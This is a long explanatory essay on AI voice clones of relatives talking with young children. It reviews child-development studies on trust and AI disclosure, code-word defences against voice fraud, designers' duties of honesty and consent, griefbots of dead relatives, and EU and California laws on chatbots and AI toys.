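Mou, Mu and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of information accuracy on the selective trust of children*, tested 120 Chinese children at kindergarten, with their parents' consent. A stranger gave each child either correct or incorrect information about the child's family, then invited the child to leave the classroom. The stranger was a woman for half of the children and a man for the other half. The table shows how many children agreed to go.

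| The adult | Facts about the family | Ages 3–4 | Ages 5–6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | Right | 68.8% | 46.7% |
| Woman | Wrong | 57.1% | 6.7% (one child) |
| Man | Right | 46.7% | 26.6% |
| Man | Wrong | 73.3% | 6.7% (one child) |

The older children clearly took the accuracy of the woman's facts into account. With the man, the difference was four children versus one, which could be luck, so Mou and colleagues go too far in saying that accuracy mattered whichever adult was asking. The younger children showed no reliable sensitivity to accuracy. They even seemed to respond better to the man's wrong facts than to his right ones, but each percentage comes from only 14 to 16 children.

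Children who agreed to go hesitated only briefly, the younger ones for about two and a half seconds and the older ones for just under four.

These figures probably overstate what would happen elsewhere. The children were in their own classroom and may have taken the adult for a member of staff, especially as two male teachers had recently started work there. Mou and colleagues add that Chinese children learn that a direct refusal is rude. The adults were also there in person and could walk a child out of the building, whereas a child obeying a voice from a speaker would have to leave alone or find someone to go with.

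Still, the results suggest why a relative's voice could be a problem. Almost all the five- and six-year-olds treated wrong facts about the family as a warning. But a child who recognises her grandmother's voice may not look for such mistakes, because the voice already seems to come from the family. Older children's skill at noticing them would then be of little use. This is an inference, but it fits with how fast people recognise a familiar voice and how little time these children took to decide.

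### What protects children

Most children who had learned about the danger of going off with strangers refused to go. Mou and colleagues counted a child as having this knowledge only if the child, her parents and her teachers all said she had been taught it. In the experiment with the man, all 34 children who refused and whose answers were analysed had this knowledge, compared with 6 of the 23 who went. In the experiment with the woman, 32 of the 33 who refused had it, compared with fewer than half of those who went.

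This doesn't prove that the teaching caused the refusals. Mou and colleagues didn't randomly choose which children were taught. Older children are more likely both to remember what they have learned and to refuse, and the figures for knowledge aren't broken down by age. The researchers also questioned the children straight after the invitation, when a child who had just agreed to go might well have said that nobody had told her not to. Even so, the link is strong in both experiments, and safety teaching takes few resources.

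The usual lesson, never to go anywhere with a stranger, may not cover a cloned voice. A child can follow it perfectly and still do what a voice like her grandmother's tells her, because her grandmother isn't a stranger. A rule about actions should work better than a rule about people. For example, a child could learn to ask the adult looking after her before she goes anywhere, whoever tells her to go. She doesn't need to detect a clone to follow this rule, and it also applies when the real grandmother is speaking.

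Some families agree on a secret code word that a caller must give to prove who they are. Kuch and colleagues list code words and software that detects synthetic speech among the promising defences against voice impersonation. A clone copies the sound of a voice from a recording, so the person using it won't know the word unless somebody has told them.

Code words probably suit adults and older children better than four-year-olds. A young child has to remember to ask for the word, refuse somebody who sounds like Grandma but doesn't know the word, and keep it secret from everyone else, including a friendly voice that asks for it. Parents could ask for the word instead, or hang up and call the relative's usual number. Del Mastro discovered the fraud by calling her daughter directly, but she had already sent the money.

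A family that uses a code word should also keep it away from talking toys and storytelling apps. If a child tells the word to a speaker that uses Grandma's voice, the speaker could repeat it, and the word would no longer show that the real Grandma was speaking.

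## What a child understands when told that a voice is an AI

A parent who hears a child chatting with a copy of her grandmother's voice may say, "That isn't Grandma, it's an AI." This is a disclosure, which means telling or showing a listener that AI generated a voice and that it isn't the person it sounds like. Adults find the sentence simple because they know what follows from it. A four-year-old has to understand four things before it helps her decide about the wolves:

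- A machine is making the sound.
- Grandma isn't there, either in the room or at the other end of a line.
- Grandma never said these words.
- The answer may be wrong.

A child can understand some of these without the others, as she does if she takes the voice for a recording of Grandma.

### What each part asks of a child

To accept that a machine is speaking, a child has to distinguish how a voice sounds from what is producing it. The psychologist John Flavell and his colleagues tested a similar ability in the 1980s with a sponge that looked like a rock. Children squeezed it, then said what it looked like and what it really was. Three-year-olds tended to give the same answer to both questions, often "a sponge". Most children could tell appearance from reality by about age five.

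Three-year-olds did better when other researchers later asked them to hand over something to wipe up a spill, so their earlier difficulty was probably due partly to the questions. But a child can squeeze a sponge and feel that it isn't a rock, and she has no similar way to test a voice.

A child also has to understand that Grandma isn't there when a speaker uses her voice. Flavell's group asked children whether popcorn shown on a television would spill if somebody turned the set upside down. Three-year-olds often said it would, and four-year-olds mostly knew it wouldn't. Children learn from phone calls that Grandma can be somewhere else and still be listening, but that isn't true of a cloned voice. A speaker that answers questions behaves much more like a phone than like an audiobook. A parent could video-call Grandma while the speaker is reading, so that the child sees the real Grandma with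 her mouth closed.

Children probably find it hardest to understand that Grandma never said the words, because the recordings they know play back what someone said. A demonstration might work better than an explanation. If a child makes up a silly sentence, such as "I keep a crocodile in the bath", and then hears it in Grandma's voice, the child has good evidence that people can make the voice say anything.

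A child who understands that a voice is an AI may still believe what it says, because she may think that machines are always right. Andries and Robertson (2023), in *Alexa doesn't have that many feelings*, gave questionnaires to 166 Scottish children aged 8 to 11, nearly all of whom had a smart speaker at home. When asked whether Alexa always gives correct information, 35% said yes, 44% said maybe and 21% said no. Among the eight-year-olds, 40% said yes.

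Since older children tend to rely on devices for facts, telling a seven-year-old that "it's only a computer" could make her more confident in its answer. A parent who wants her to doubt the answer has to say so, for example by telling her that the speaker sometimes makes things up.

### What children think assistants are

Most children already know that a smart speaker isn't a person. In the Scottish questionnaire, 82% called technology like Alexa "artificial intelligence", 15% called it an object and only 1% called it human. The same children were much less sure what an artificial intelligence is like:

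| Question about smart speakers | Yes | Maybe | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it have feelings? | 28% | 37% | 35% |
| Can it feel offended? | 23% | 50% | 27% |
| Does it have friends? | 22% | 42% | 36% |
| Can it think for itself? | 29% | 39% | 32% |
| Does it choose to do things? | 13% | 32% | 55% |
| Is it smart? | 79% | 12% | 9% |

Andries and Robertson also interviewed 28 children from about the age of six, in small groups. Some thought that Alexa sings "Happy Birthday" because it is happy, or that it is sulking when it goes quiet after a user shouts at it. Others said it was safer to be polite to it in case there was someone inside. One girl suggested putting a gravestone in the garden if her Alexa broke.

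Over half of the children who filled in the questionnaire said it was wrong to throw away a broken speaker. Many of those interviewed objected on environmental grounds and wanted to repair it, so the questionnaire result isn't necessarily a sign of affection.

Younger children see these devices as more humanlike. *Alexa, are you real?*, by Hamzagic, describes a 2020 study by Xu and Warschauer in which at least 85% of children aged three to six thought a smart speaker had mental abilities such as remembering things, and at least 65% thought it had emotional ones. About one in six described it as a human or a girl. All the children who thought it was a living being were three years old, and every six-year-old saw it as a manufactured object. Some children chose neither, and called it magic or said it was like a human but not one.

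In *The minds of machines*, Flanagan, Wong and Kushnir (2023) measured how children's beliefs about AI and robots change with age. They showed 127 American children aged 4 to 11 short videos of Alexa, a Roomba robot vacuum cleaner and the humanoid robot Nao, and asked what each could do and how people should treat it. Children answered each question on a scale from 0 (no) to 3 (a lot).

Children rated Alexa 1.06 on average for mental abilities such as thinking and knowing good from bad, close to Nao's 1.19 and well above the vacuum cleaner's 0.66. Its lack of a face or body hardly lowered its rating. Ratings fell by about 0.16 for each year of age. The children averaged seven and a half years old, so a typical four-year-old would rate Alexa near 1.6 and an eleven-year-old near 0.5.

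Children of all ages tended to say that hitting or yelling at the devices was wrong, and younger children felt this more strongly. But they objected to mistreating the vacuum cleaner (1.84) almost as much as mistreating Alexa (1.95). Some may have been applying a household rule against breaking things, so their answers are weak evidence about whether they thought Alexa could suffer.

Flanagan and colleagues also described a device doing what someone had programmed it to do, and asked children whether it could have chosen otherwise. For Alexa, 58% said it could. The experimenter explained to 16 children that "programmed" means someone made the device do something, and 81% of them said the devices could choose, compared with 49% of the rest. The explanation clearly didn't correct the mistake, but it probably didn't cause it either, because the researchers gave it only to children who seemed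 confused or asked for it.

Children can hold beliefs about machines that adults would find contradictory. Diane Poulin-Dubois, who worked on the experiments with Nao and Cozmo, told The Sector that older preschoolers know a robot is mechanical inside and still believe it can think and feel. In Hoffman, Owen and Calvert (2021), *Parent Reports of Young Children's Parasocial Relationships with Conversational Agents*, parents of 92 young children said their children had close emotional ties to assistants and treated them as having feelings.

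A six-year-old already knows that the voice is a machine, so telling her only that doesn't change her belief that it knows a lot and likes her.

### What happens when somebody tells them

Researchers have tested disclosures mostly with robots and mostly with children over seven. The closest thing to a thorough test is *Transparency about a Robot's Lack of Human Psychological Capacities* (van Straten, Peter and colleagues, 2020), in which 144 Dutch children aged eight and nine each spent about 12 minutes with a Nao robot that chatted, told a story, danced and played a guessing game. An adult sitting beside them interrupted 14 times.

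With half the children, the adult explained what the robot lacked. After the story, for instance, she said that it had been put into Nao's computer beforehand and that robots can only say what is in their computer. With the other half, she made unrelated remarks of the same length, such as that fairytales often feature dragons. The children then rated the robot from 1 to 5:

| What children rated | Unrelated remarks | Explanations |
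|---|---|---|
| It is alive | 2.95 | 1.79 |
| It has humanlike abilities | 3.53 | 1.60 |
| It is similar to me | 2.74 | 1.89 |
| Being with it feels like being with a person | 3.78 | 3.46 |
| I trust it | 4.33 | 3.89 |
| I feel close to it | 3.89 | 3.75 |

Every difference was statistically reliable except the one for closeness. The explanations changed what children thought the robot was far more than how they felt about it. Some of the large drop in humanlike abilities may reflect children repeating what they had just heard, because the questions closely matched the explanations. But a differently worded measure also fell considerably, from 3.53 to 2.22.

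The drop in trust was modest. The scores of children who heard the explanations were spread almost twice as widely as the other children's, which suggests that some lost a good deal of trust and others hardly any. Trust here meant believing that the robot was honest and well-meaning. The experiment didn't test whether the children would have believed what it said about wolves.

Earlier studies had found that such information made little difference. In *Effects of Framing a Robot as a Social Agent*, Kory Westlund, Martinez and colleagues introduced a fluffy robot called Tega to 22 children aged three to seven. An adult presented Tega to some children as a new friend. With the others, the adult presented Tega as a robot and called it "it". Both groups later gave similar answers. All the children said the robot could be happy and 74% said it could think, although 84% knew that a person had made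 it.

The way the robot was introduced did have subtler effects. Of the parents whose children had met the robot as a "friend", 55% remarked that their child was less shy or more talkative than usual, and no parent in the other group did. With 22 children, the study could have detected only very large differences in belief. Calling a robot "it" is also a weak hint, and nobody told the children that the robot couldn't think or feel.

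Van Straten and colleagues think their message worked because of its content. Children already accept that a person built the robot, so hearing about its machinery changes little, but hearing that it doesn't understand or feel contradicts what they believe. Repetition could explain the result just as well. The adult made more than one remark a minute, a rate that would mean 23 interruptions in a 20-minute bedtime story.

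Who tells the child may also matter. Van Straten and colleagues had an adult explain the robot's limits, reasoning that children would find her more credible and that a robot describing its own limits would seem self-aware. In later experiments, the robot gave the explanation itself. In *Transparent robots* (2023), 276 children aged eight to ten met a robot that either did or didn't tell them it was a machine without human psychological abilities. The children it told felt less close to it and trusted it less.

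However, in another experiment with 168 children aged seven to ten, van Straten, Peter and Kühne found no effect on closeness or trust, either when the robot described itself or when the children could see a person operating it. Seeing the operator did make children think the robot was less independent and less humanlike. The 2023 experiment is probably the better guide because it was larger and compared only two groups, but the effect it found can't be very dependable.

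A cloned voice has more trouble than the Nao robot in telling a child what it is, because the child hears the statement in the very voice it asks them to doubt. If a voice exactly like Grandma's says "I'm not really your grandma", a four-year-old may well think she is teasing, laugh and carry on.

Older children may also like a product less when it is open about being an AI. In *I am here for you* (2025), young adolescents and their parents compared a chatbot that was clear about being an AI with one that talked like a friend. The adolescents found the friendly one more likable and trustworthy, but no more helpful. Several adolescents said they valued the open chatbot's honesty, and parents were more likely than their children to prefer it.

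#### Labels on advertising

For children under seven, the closest evidence on labels comes from advertising. In the 1970s, American broadcasters put short announcements between children's programmes and the commercials. Edward Palmer and Cynthia McDowell tested these in 1979 and found that they did little to help kindergarten and first-grade children recognise a commercial. In 2004 an American Psychological Association task force concluded that children can usually tell commercials from programmes by about the age of five, but don't understand that commercials are meant to persuade them until about seven or eight.

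Children may recognise a commercial years before they know how to respond to it. With AI voices, they probably also know that a machine is speaking before they know that its answers need checking. The comparison is limited, though. A commercial looks and sounds different from the programme around it, which helps a child see what the label refers to, while a good voice clone sounds just like Grandma. An advertising label also warns that somebody wants something from the child. An AI speaker can give a wrong answer when nobody wants anything from her, so a child who has learned to watch for people selling things won't be on her guard.

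### Four ways to tell a child

A product or a parent can disclose an AI voice in several ways. These are predictions of what children of two ages could take from each, based on the evidence above:

| Form of disclosure | A 3-year-old | A 6-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence at the start | Very little | That a machine is speaking |
| A reminder before each answer | Perhaps a signal to ask a parent, if she has practised it | That the machine, and not Grandma, is answering, and that it may be wrong |
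| A different voice for answers | That somebody else is talking | That the answer isn't Grandma's |
| An explanation from a parent | A demonstration and a simple rule | All four parts, with some practice |

Telling a child at the start that a voice is an AI is the easiest way to inform her, but also the one she is most likely to miss. She is told before she has heard the voice, and by the time she asks a question, she may have been listening for ten minutes to what sounds like her grandmother. Remembering what she was told may be hard at age three, when children already struggle to remember which of two women called a spoon a duck.

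A reminder that the voice is an AI works better if it comes when the child needs it. During *Little Red Riding Hood* it hardly matters who wrote the words, because nobody is claiming that the wolf is real. It matters when the child asks a real question, so a speaker could tell the story without reminders and say "This is the computer answering, and I might be wrong" before each reply. Children may stop noticing a sentence they hear every night. Each robot experiment lasted a single session, so the experiments can't show how quickly this happens.

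A difference that a child can hear relies less on her memory. If a device read the story in Grandma's voice and answered questions in its own, even a three-year-old would probably hear that a different speaker was answering. She might not know that it was a machine, but she would be less likely to think the answer came from Grandma. Adding a robotic buzz to Grandma's voice would be a worse solution. Four- and five-year-olds are less likely to believe speech that is hard to hear, so the buzz might lower a child's trust without teaching her anything.

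Children may not mind a voice that sounds artificial. *What Do Children and Parents Want and Perceive in Conversational Agents?* (2022), a study of 49 people from several countries, found that children saw existing assistants as warmer and more human than their parents did, but described an ideal assistant that was more artificial. The participants also trusted assistants more than parents and friends to give correct information. An artificial voice would therefore do more to protect a child's trust in their grandmother than to protect the child from a wrong answer.

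Unlike a product, a parent can notice that the child has misunderstood and answer questions. With a three-year-old, she might make the speaker say something silly and teach one rule, such as "if you want to know something real, ask me." With a six-year-old, she can go through the whole explanation. Some children aged six to ten already have a useful idea to build on. Andries and Robertson describe a German study in which children reasoned that people make machines, so machines can't be cleverer than people.

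What a child is told about a device should be true of that device. "Robots can only say what is in their computer" was true of the Nao robot, which told a prepared story. A language model composes sentences that nobody wrote beforehand, so a child who had learned that rule might think somebody had checked the answer about the wolves. "It guesses what to say, and sometimes it guesses wrong" is closer to the truth and no harder to understand.

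### Pretence and deception

Some families will want to treat an AI that speaks in Grandma's voice as a game, and children are good at this kind of game. From about the age of two, a child can hold a banana to her ear and chat into it without expecting an answer. Pretending differs from deception because everyone taking part knows that what they are acting out isn't true.

Whether a cloned voice is a game depends on what the child knows, whatever the parent intends. A father who says "Grandma's going to read to you" may mean it playfully, but his daughter may believe that her grandmother is really going to read. If, as StoryBee promises a travelling father, his daughter doesn't know the difference, then she is being deceived, even if kindly.

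Van Straten and colleagues mention that some writers see social robots as a form of stage magic. The comparison is fair for adults, who know when they buy a ticket that the magician uses tricks, but a young child at bedtime hasn't agreed to anything similar. According to Hoehl, Krenn and Vincze, in *Honest machines?*, robots and assistants are usually designed to seem social and trustworthy, so the device encourages her to treat the pretence as real.

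The line between real and pretend is also less firm for children than the definitions suggest. In 1991, Paul Harris and colleagues asked four- and six-year-olds to imagine a creature, such as a monster, inside an empty box. The children agreed that it was only pretend, but when the experimenter left them alone, many went to touch or open the box, and some later admitted wondering whether something was in there. A child may likewise know during the day that the speaker isn't Grandma but feel less certain in the dark.

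A child who is certain that a voice is an AI can still believe what it says. In the same way, a father might growl in a bear's voice that the bear is hungry and the soup is hot. His daughter knows there is no bear, but she still blows on the soup. She understands that the bear's hunger is pretend and that her father, who has touched the bowl, is really warning her about the soup.

Children often learn useful things from pretend characters in this way, and it usually works because the person speaking as the character knows something. When the child asks Grandma's voice about the wolves, she also steps out of the game and expects a real answer, but this time the voice doesn't come from a father who has been in the woods. The child can know that Grandma isn't speaking, enjoy the pretence, and still take the answer as seriously as the warning about the soup.

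A parent can find out how much a child has understood by asking her a few questions after the speaker tells a story in Grandma's voice, such as "Where is Grandma now?", "Can she hear you?", "Did she say that about the wolves?" and "How could we find out if it's true?" Very young children sometimes give the answer they think an adult wants, so it helps to ask on more than one evening. A child who says that Grandma is at home, can't hear her, and never said anything about wolves can safely go on playing. The last question also gives her a reason to ring Grandma.

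## What designers owe children

A parent can correct a child who thinks Grandma answered a question about wolves, but the company behind the speaker decides whether Grandma's voice answers such questions. Its designers also know things the family can't tell by listening, such as which program wrote the answer and how often its answers are guesses. Because of this control and knowledge, the designers have duties to the child that her parents can't carry out for them.

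### How a talking toy behaved with young children

Few researchers have watched children under five use a toy that talks back. Emily Goodacre and Jenny Gibson of the University of Cambridge did so as part of a year-long project called AI in the Early Years. They released their first report on 13 March 2026, according to *New Report Calls for AI Toy Safety Standards* (2026), a notice from CHIA, a Cambridge research centre.

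The University of Cambridge Faculty of Education's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* describes how researchers filmed 14 children at London children's centres playing with Gabbo, a soft toy from Curio Interactive. They then interviewed each child and a parent, using a drawing activity to help the conversation. They also surveyed people who work with young children, and held focus groups and workshops with some of them and with 19 leaders of children's charities. According to Sim's *AI-Powered Toys Spark Child ‘Psychological Safety’ Concerns*, the children were three to five years old and Gabbo used a chatbot from OpenAI.

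The children hugged and kissed Gabbo and told it they loved it. When one five-year-old said "I love you", it replied with a reminder to ensure that "interactions adhere to the guidelines provided". When a three-year-old said "I'm sad", it misheard, said it was a happy little bot and asked what to talk about next. It sometimes ignored children's interruptions, and it mistook parents' voices for the child's.

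A child may soon forget an odd reply from a teddy bear. But if she told the toy "I love you" and it replied with a notice about guidelines in a clone of her grandmother's voice, it would sound to her as if her grandmother had said it.

Fourteen children are enough to reveal common problems but too few to show how common they are. If a problem affects one child in ten, a group of 14 has a 77% chance of including at least one affected child (1 − 0.9¹⁴). If it affects one child in 100, the chance is only 13%, so the researchers could easily have missed a rare but serious harm. The children were also using such a toy for the first time, so the study can't show what happens after months of nightly use.

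Most of the parents and educators thought AI toys could help children learn to communicate, but Goodacre and Gibson recommend clearer regulation, safety labels, better privacy policies and tighter control over who can build products on AI models. They also want limits on how much toys encourage children to befriend or confide in them. They say manufacturers should test toys with children and consult safeguarding specialists before selling them. Gibson told Dezeen (2026) that designers should work closely with families and experts in child development.

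The researchers advise families to keep AI toys in shared rooms, where a parent can hear the conversation. An AI toy that tells bedtime stories is used in the bedroom, where parents have the hardest time listening in, so its designers can't count on an adult to notice when it says something wrong.

### Answering "Are you really Grandma?"

A speaker should tell the truth when a child asks whether it is really Grandma. A child who asks is already unsure, and her doubt lets her blame the machine for its mistakes. Saying yes removes that doubt just as she is trying to check it. A good reply is short and tells her where Grandma is: "No, I'm a computer that can sound like Grandma. Grandma is at her house." The speaker should say this in its own voice, so that the child doesn't think Grandma is teasing.

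Pretend play makes this duty harder to apply. In *Little Red Riding Hood*, a wolf in a nightcap claims to be Grandma, and a child playing along may ask "Are you really Grandma?" because she wants to hear the wolf's answer. Gabbo handled pretend play badly when a three-year-old offered it an imaginary present. It said, truthfully, that it couldn't open the present and changed the subject, and this ended the game.

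Designers often won't know whether a child is playing, so the speaker should treat an ambiguous question as serious. If the child was playing, a truthful answer interrupts the game for a few seconds, and the speaker can then offer to resume it. But a playful answer to a serious question could leave a child believing for months that her grandmother talks to her through the speaker.

A child who is certain that she is talking to Grandma won't ask whether the voice is an AI. She will say "When are you coming to see me?" or "Do you remember the beach?" A speaker that says it is an AI only when asked won't help her, even though children like her are the most mistaken.

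Designers also have to stop the speaker from claiming, unprompted, to be a child's grandmother. "I'm Grandma" does this openly, and "I had such fun at the beach" does it by implication. A language model told to play Grandma will readily produce sentences like the second.

A rule against saying "I" should cover only what the speaker says to the child as itself, since characters in stories say "I" too. Even then, a grandmother could honestly record "I love you, sleep tight" for the end of each story, because whether a sentence in her voice is honest depends largely on who chose the words.

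### Whose words the voice speaks

Designers could let a cloned voice speak only words that its owner recorded, wrote or approved. A child who hears Grandma's voice takes what it says as Grandma's testimony, and under this rule she would be roughly right:

| What the child hears in Grandma's voice | What she can rightly conclude | What Grandma has to do |
|---|---|---|
| A recording of Grandma | Grandma said this | Read it aloud |
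| A clone reading a text that Grandma wrote or checked | Grandma agrees with this | Write it or read it through |
| A clone reading a book from Grandma's list | Grandma thinks this is a good book for her | Choose the books |
| A clone reading a story that a program wrote that evening | Nothing about Grandma | Nothing |
| A clone answering the child's questions | Nothing about Grandma | Nothing |

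The rule gives sensible results in some unusual cases. A father who has lost his speech to motor neurone disease may type what he wants to say to his daughter and have a clone of his old voice speak it. The rule allows this, whatever the topic, because he chooses every word. It would forbid the same device from reading out a chatbot's replies in his voice.

Translation is a harder case. Suppose a grandmother who speaks only Polish talks to her English-speaking grandchild through a program that translates her words and speaks them in her voice. She can't check the English, so the child may hear her voice say something she didn't mean. But the thoughts are hers, and if the child's reply makes no sense, she can notice and try again. That seems close enough to approving the words, provided the child's parents know how the program works.

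Approval can also become meaningless. A grandmother who ticks a box marked "all stories" hasn't approved any particular story. A 20-minute story read aloud at 150 words a minute has 3,000 words. An adult who reads silently at 240 words a minute would need about 12 minutes to check it, so checking a new story every night saves little effort compared with reading aloud. Choosing 30 published books once is more realistic, and young children often want the same story again.

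When the child interrupts the story with a real question, the speaker can answer in its own voice. It could also offer to send the question to Grandma, who could record a reply the next day. The child would wait longer for Grandma's reply, but it would come from someone who may have walked in those woods.

### Admitting ignorance and correcting mistakes

Young children tend to prefer a speaker that gives an exact answer, even when nobody could know it. Designers who adjust a product to suit children's preferences will therefore end up with one that guesses. Designers who want it to respond "I don't know" instead have to accept that their youngest users may like it less.

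The speaker in the earlier example gets ten out of 50 uncheckable questions wrong. Suppose its designers have it say "I don't know, ask Mum" when it is unsure, and it does so for 15 of the 50, including eight of the ten it would have got wrong. It now answers 35 questions and gets two wrong, so 94% of its answers are right instead of 80%. The child misses seven right answers, but each time she has a reason to ask her mother.

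The improvement depends on how well the model identifies its doubtful answers. If it declined 15 questions at random, it would still get about seven of the other 35 wrong, an accuracy of only 80%. Designers should test how well the model identifies doubtful answers before they rely on it to do so.

Somebody has to notice a mistake before it can be corrected. A parent who wasn't in the room needs a list of what the speaker told the child, and the speaker then has to tell the child which answer was wrong: "Yesterday I said there were no wolves in the woods. That was a mistake." Five-year-olds can change their minds about things they heard earlier, but they easily forget who said them. An apology without the right answer does little good, and it may lead the child to trust the speaker more than it deserves.

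Such a list is also a record of a child's private conversations, and many parents in the Cambridge study worried about what the toy might record and where the recordings would go. A speaker could store the list on the device, show it only to the parents and delete it after a week. That would give parents time to correct most mistakes without keeping a history of everything the child has said at bedtime.

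### Consent from the person who owns the voice

If an AI speaker uses a clone of a grandmother's voice, her grandchild may hold its mistakes against her. Designers should therefore ask her permission directly, since a parent can make decisions for a child but not for the child's grandmother. They should also tell her exactly what the clone will do, because she may be happy for it to read *The Wizard of Oz* but not to give advice about strangers or sex. If she changes her mind, the company should delete both the clone and the recordings.

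Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska (2024), in *Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars*, argue that the listener should consent as well. They write about simulations of dead people, using invented but realistic products as examples. In one scenario Henry, a dying man of 67, secretly builds a chatbot of himself and leaves it to his adult children. His son ignores it and receives a stream of reminders, some from the chatbot. His daughter uses it, finds it exhausting, and asks the company to switch it off, but the company refuses because Henry has paid for 20 years.

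A four-year-old can't weigh up a product like this, so her parents have to decide for her. She can still say she doesn't like the voice, and designers should make it easy for her to switch to another without explaining why.

### The voices of dead relatives

When an AI speaker copies the voice of a relative who has died, a child loses the simplest way to find out who is speaking, which is to check with the relative. She can't call her grandmother to ask about something the speaker said, or see on a video call that her grandmother's mouth is closed while the speaker reads. Her grandmother also can't correct the speaker's mistakes.

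She may also still be learning what death is. In another of Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska's scenarios, Sam is eight when his mother, Anna, dies of a long illness. Before her death, Anna uses her messages and recordings to train a chatbot of herself on an app called Paren't. After the funeral, Sam's father tells him that Anna has gone to a better place but that he can chat to her online whenever he likes. When Sam refers to her in the past tense, the chatbot corrects him and says, "Mom will always be there for you." Later it starts to describe meeting him in person.

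Anna's consent alone didn't protect her son. She agreed to the chatbot and even helped build it, but she hadn't approved the sentences that confused him. The rule about approved words would have prevented this, because it covers what a voice says as well as whether the voice may be created.

Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska cite research suggesting that even very young children think a person's mind can survive the death of the body, and they suggest that a talking simulation could strengthen this belief. They argue that no company can show that such a simulation is harmless, and that psychologists know even less about how these products affect grieving children than about how they affect adults. They don't claim to know that a simulation would do harm, and their invented scenarios can't settle the question.

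Their proposals are fairly moderate. They reject another scholar's idea of regulating the products as medical devices, which they find too narrow and too restrictive. They want companies to make clear that the user is talking to an AI, explain the risks beforehand, and retire chatbots in a dignified way when families ask or stop using them. They think disclosure may not be enough for children, so they recommend restricting the services to adults, but they leave the exact age limits to further research.

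When they wrote, no such service was aimed at children. Dazed has since described a viral advertisement for the app 2wai in which a grandson talks to his dead grandmother. The families most likely to want such a product are recently bereaved, and grief makes it harder to judge a sales pitch.

Hollanek also told Poland's news agency that the dead can't consent and that a chatbot can speak in their name without their approval, Polskie Radio (2025) reports. Designers can ask a living grandmother for consent, but if she has died, they can at most find out what she agreed to while she was alive. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska suggest that companies ask relatives questions such as whether they ever talked to her about how she wanted people to remember her.

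A real recording avoids most of these problems. If Grandma read *The Wizard of Oz* into a phone before she died, a parent can say "Grandma recorded this for you when she was alive", and a young child can hear the story without believing anything false. A voice clone that reads other books is a little harder to explain. A clone that converses is harder still, because the child has to accept that Grandma is dead even though Grandma's voice answers when the child speaks.

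### What the law requires

The transparency duties in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act have applied since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, companies that provide conversational AI must make sure people know they are interacting with an AI from the start of the first interaction. The Commission says this helps people "calibrate their trust in the content accordingly", using "trust" in a sense close to the one psychologists use.

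The duty doesn't apply where the AI is obvious to an average person who is well informed and observant. A four-year-old doesn't fit that description, even if a company could argue that a talking bear is obviously an AI to people who do. The Commission wants regulators to read the exception narrowly. AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator, says companies must adapt the notice to groups such as minors, and recommends repeating it during use.

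The Act also covers deepfakes, including audio that resembles a real person and would falsely seem authentic. A good clone of a grandmother's voice fits this definition. Only people and organisations that use AI professionally have to label deepfakes, so a father who clones his mother's voice for his daughter doesn't have to tell her it is a clone. Companies must also put a machine-readable mark in synthetic audio, though those whose systems were on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to start. A child can't hear the mark, but software could use it to alert a parent.

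California's first law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers AI systems that hold humanlike conversations, can meet a person's social needs and can keep up a relationship over time. Companies must tell users they know to be minors that they are interacting with an AI. According to TechInformed, they must repeat this every three hours, so a child who listens for 20 minutes at bedtime will not hear the reminder.

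A second law, SB 1119, which the governor approved on 10 September 2026, replaces these duties (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). From 1 July 2027, companies that let children use companion chatbots must give them a notice in child-appropriate language and repeat it periodically. They must also take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from claiming to be human or to understand a child because of a special relationship with her. For example, a chatbot that said "I'm Grandma, and I know you better than anyone" would break both rules.

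The new law appears to leave a six-month gap in protection for minors. It removes SB 243's duties towards them without giving a date, so those duties would normally end on 1 January 2027, before the new ones start. During the gap, companies would still have to disclose the AI if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human, which is again a test for adults.

California has gone further on toys. SB 867, as published in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026), bans the manufacture and sale of any toy that includes a companion chatbot until 1 January 2031. It gives no starting date, so the usual date of 1 January 2027 should apply, and Toy News Online's *Cute Companions or Hidden Hazards?* (2026) reports the same date. The bill defines a toy as a physical product for children under 16 to play with, so the ban covers a bear that chats in Grandma's voice but not a phone app.

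American federal law protects the child's voice more than the grandmother's. Rules under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act generally require companies to get a parent's permission before they collect personal information online from children under 13. The Federal Trade Commission added voiceprints, data that can identify a person by voice, to the information covered, in changes that most companies had to follow by 22 April 2026. The rules don't apply to a grandmother who records a sample of her own voice in an app, because she is an adult.

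| Rule | Does it reach a clone of Grandma's voice? |
|---|---|
| EU duty to disclose an AI | Yes, if the clone holds conversations, but not if it only reads stories |
| EU duty to label deepfakes | Yes for professional users, but not for a parent at home |
| California's rules on companion chatbots | Yes, if the clone can keep up a relationship with the child |
| California's ban on chatbot toys, from January 2027 | Yes, if a toy converses in the voice, but not if an app does |
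| US children's privacy rules | Only the child's voice and other data about her |

California exempts a smart speaker that acts as a voice assistant, as long as it doesn't sustain a relationship or produce output likely to cause an emotional response. A speaker that answers in a grandmother's voice would probably not meet that condition. But none of these laws directly forbids companies from giving a chatbot a relative's voice or requires them to limit the voice to words the relative approved.

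### What AI companies promise

Under the constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026, Claude should never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely wants to know whether they are talking to a human, even while it plays a character that another company has designed. Claude has to judge whether a question is sincere or part of a game, and the rule helps only children who ask. Anthropic's own app is for adults, but the company acknowledges in the constitution that minors may reach Claude through other companies' products, and it leaves Claude to use its judgement.

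In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. They include being open with teenagers about what an AI is. The children who played with the AI toy Gabbo were three to five, and an explanation that works for a teenager may mean nothing to them.

Policies on cloned voices deal mainly with consent. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska quote a 2023 OpenAI policy that required a chatbot simulating a real person to have either that person's consent or a clear label such as "simulated". A company could therefore have simulated a grandmother without her consent, using a label her grandchild didn't understand. When OpenAI previewed a voice-cloning model in 2024, it asked its partners for both the speaker's consent and a disclosure to listeners, which is a much better rule.

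A company can enforce its policy only against its own customers. OpenAI reportedly cut off Project December, a website that lets people chat with simulations of the dead, for breaking its safety guidelines, but the site came back with its own technology. A company's policy also cannot stop someone from cloning a voice with a freely downloadable model such as Qwen3-TTS.

### Should a relative's voice answer questions at all?

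People who accept all these duties can still disagree about whether a speaker that meets them should chat with a child under five in Grandma's voice.

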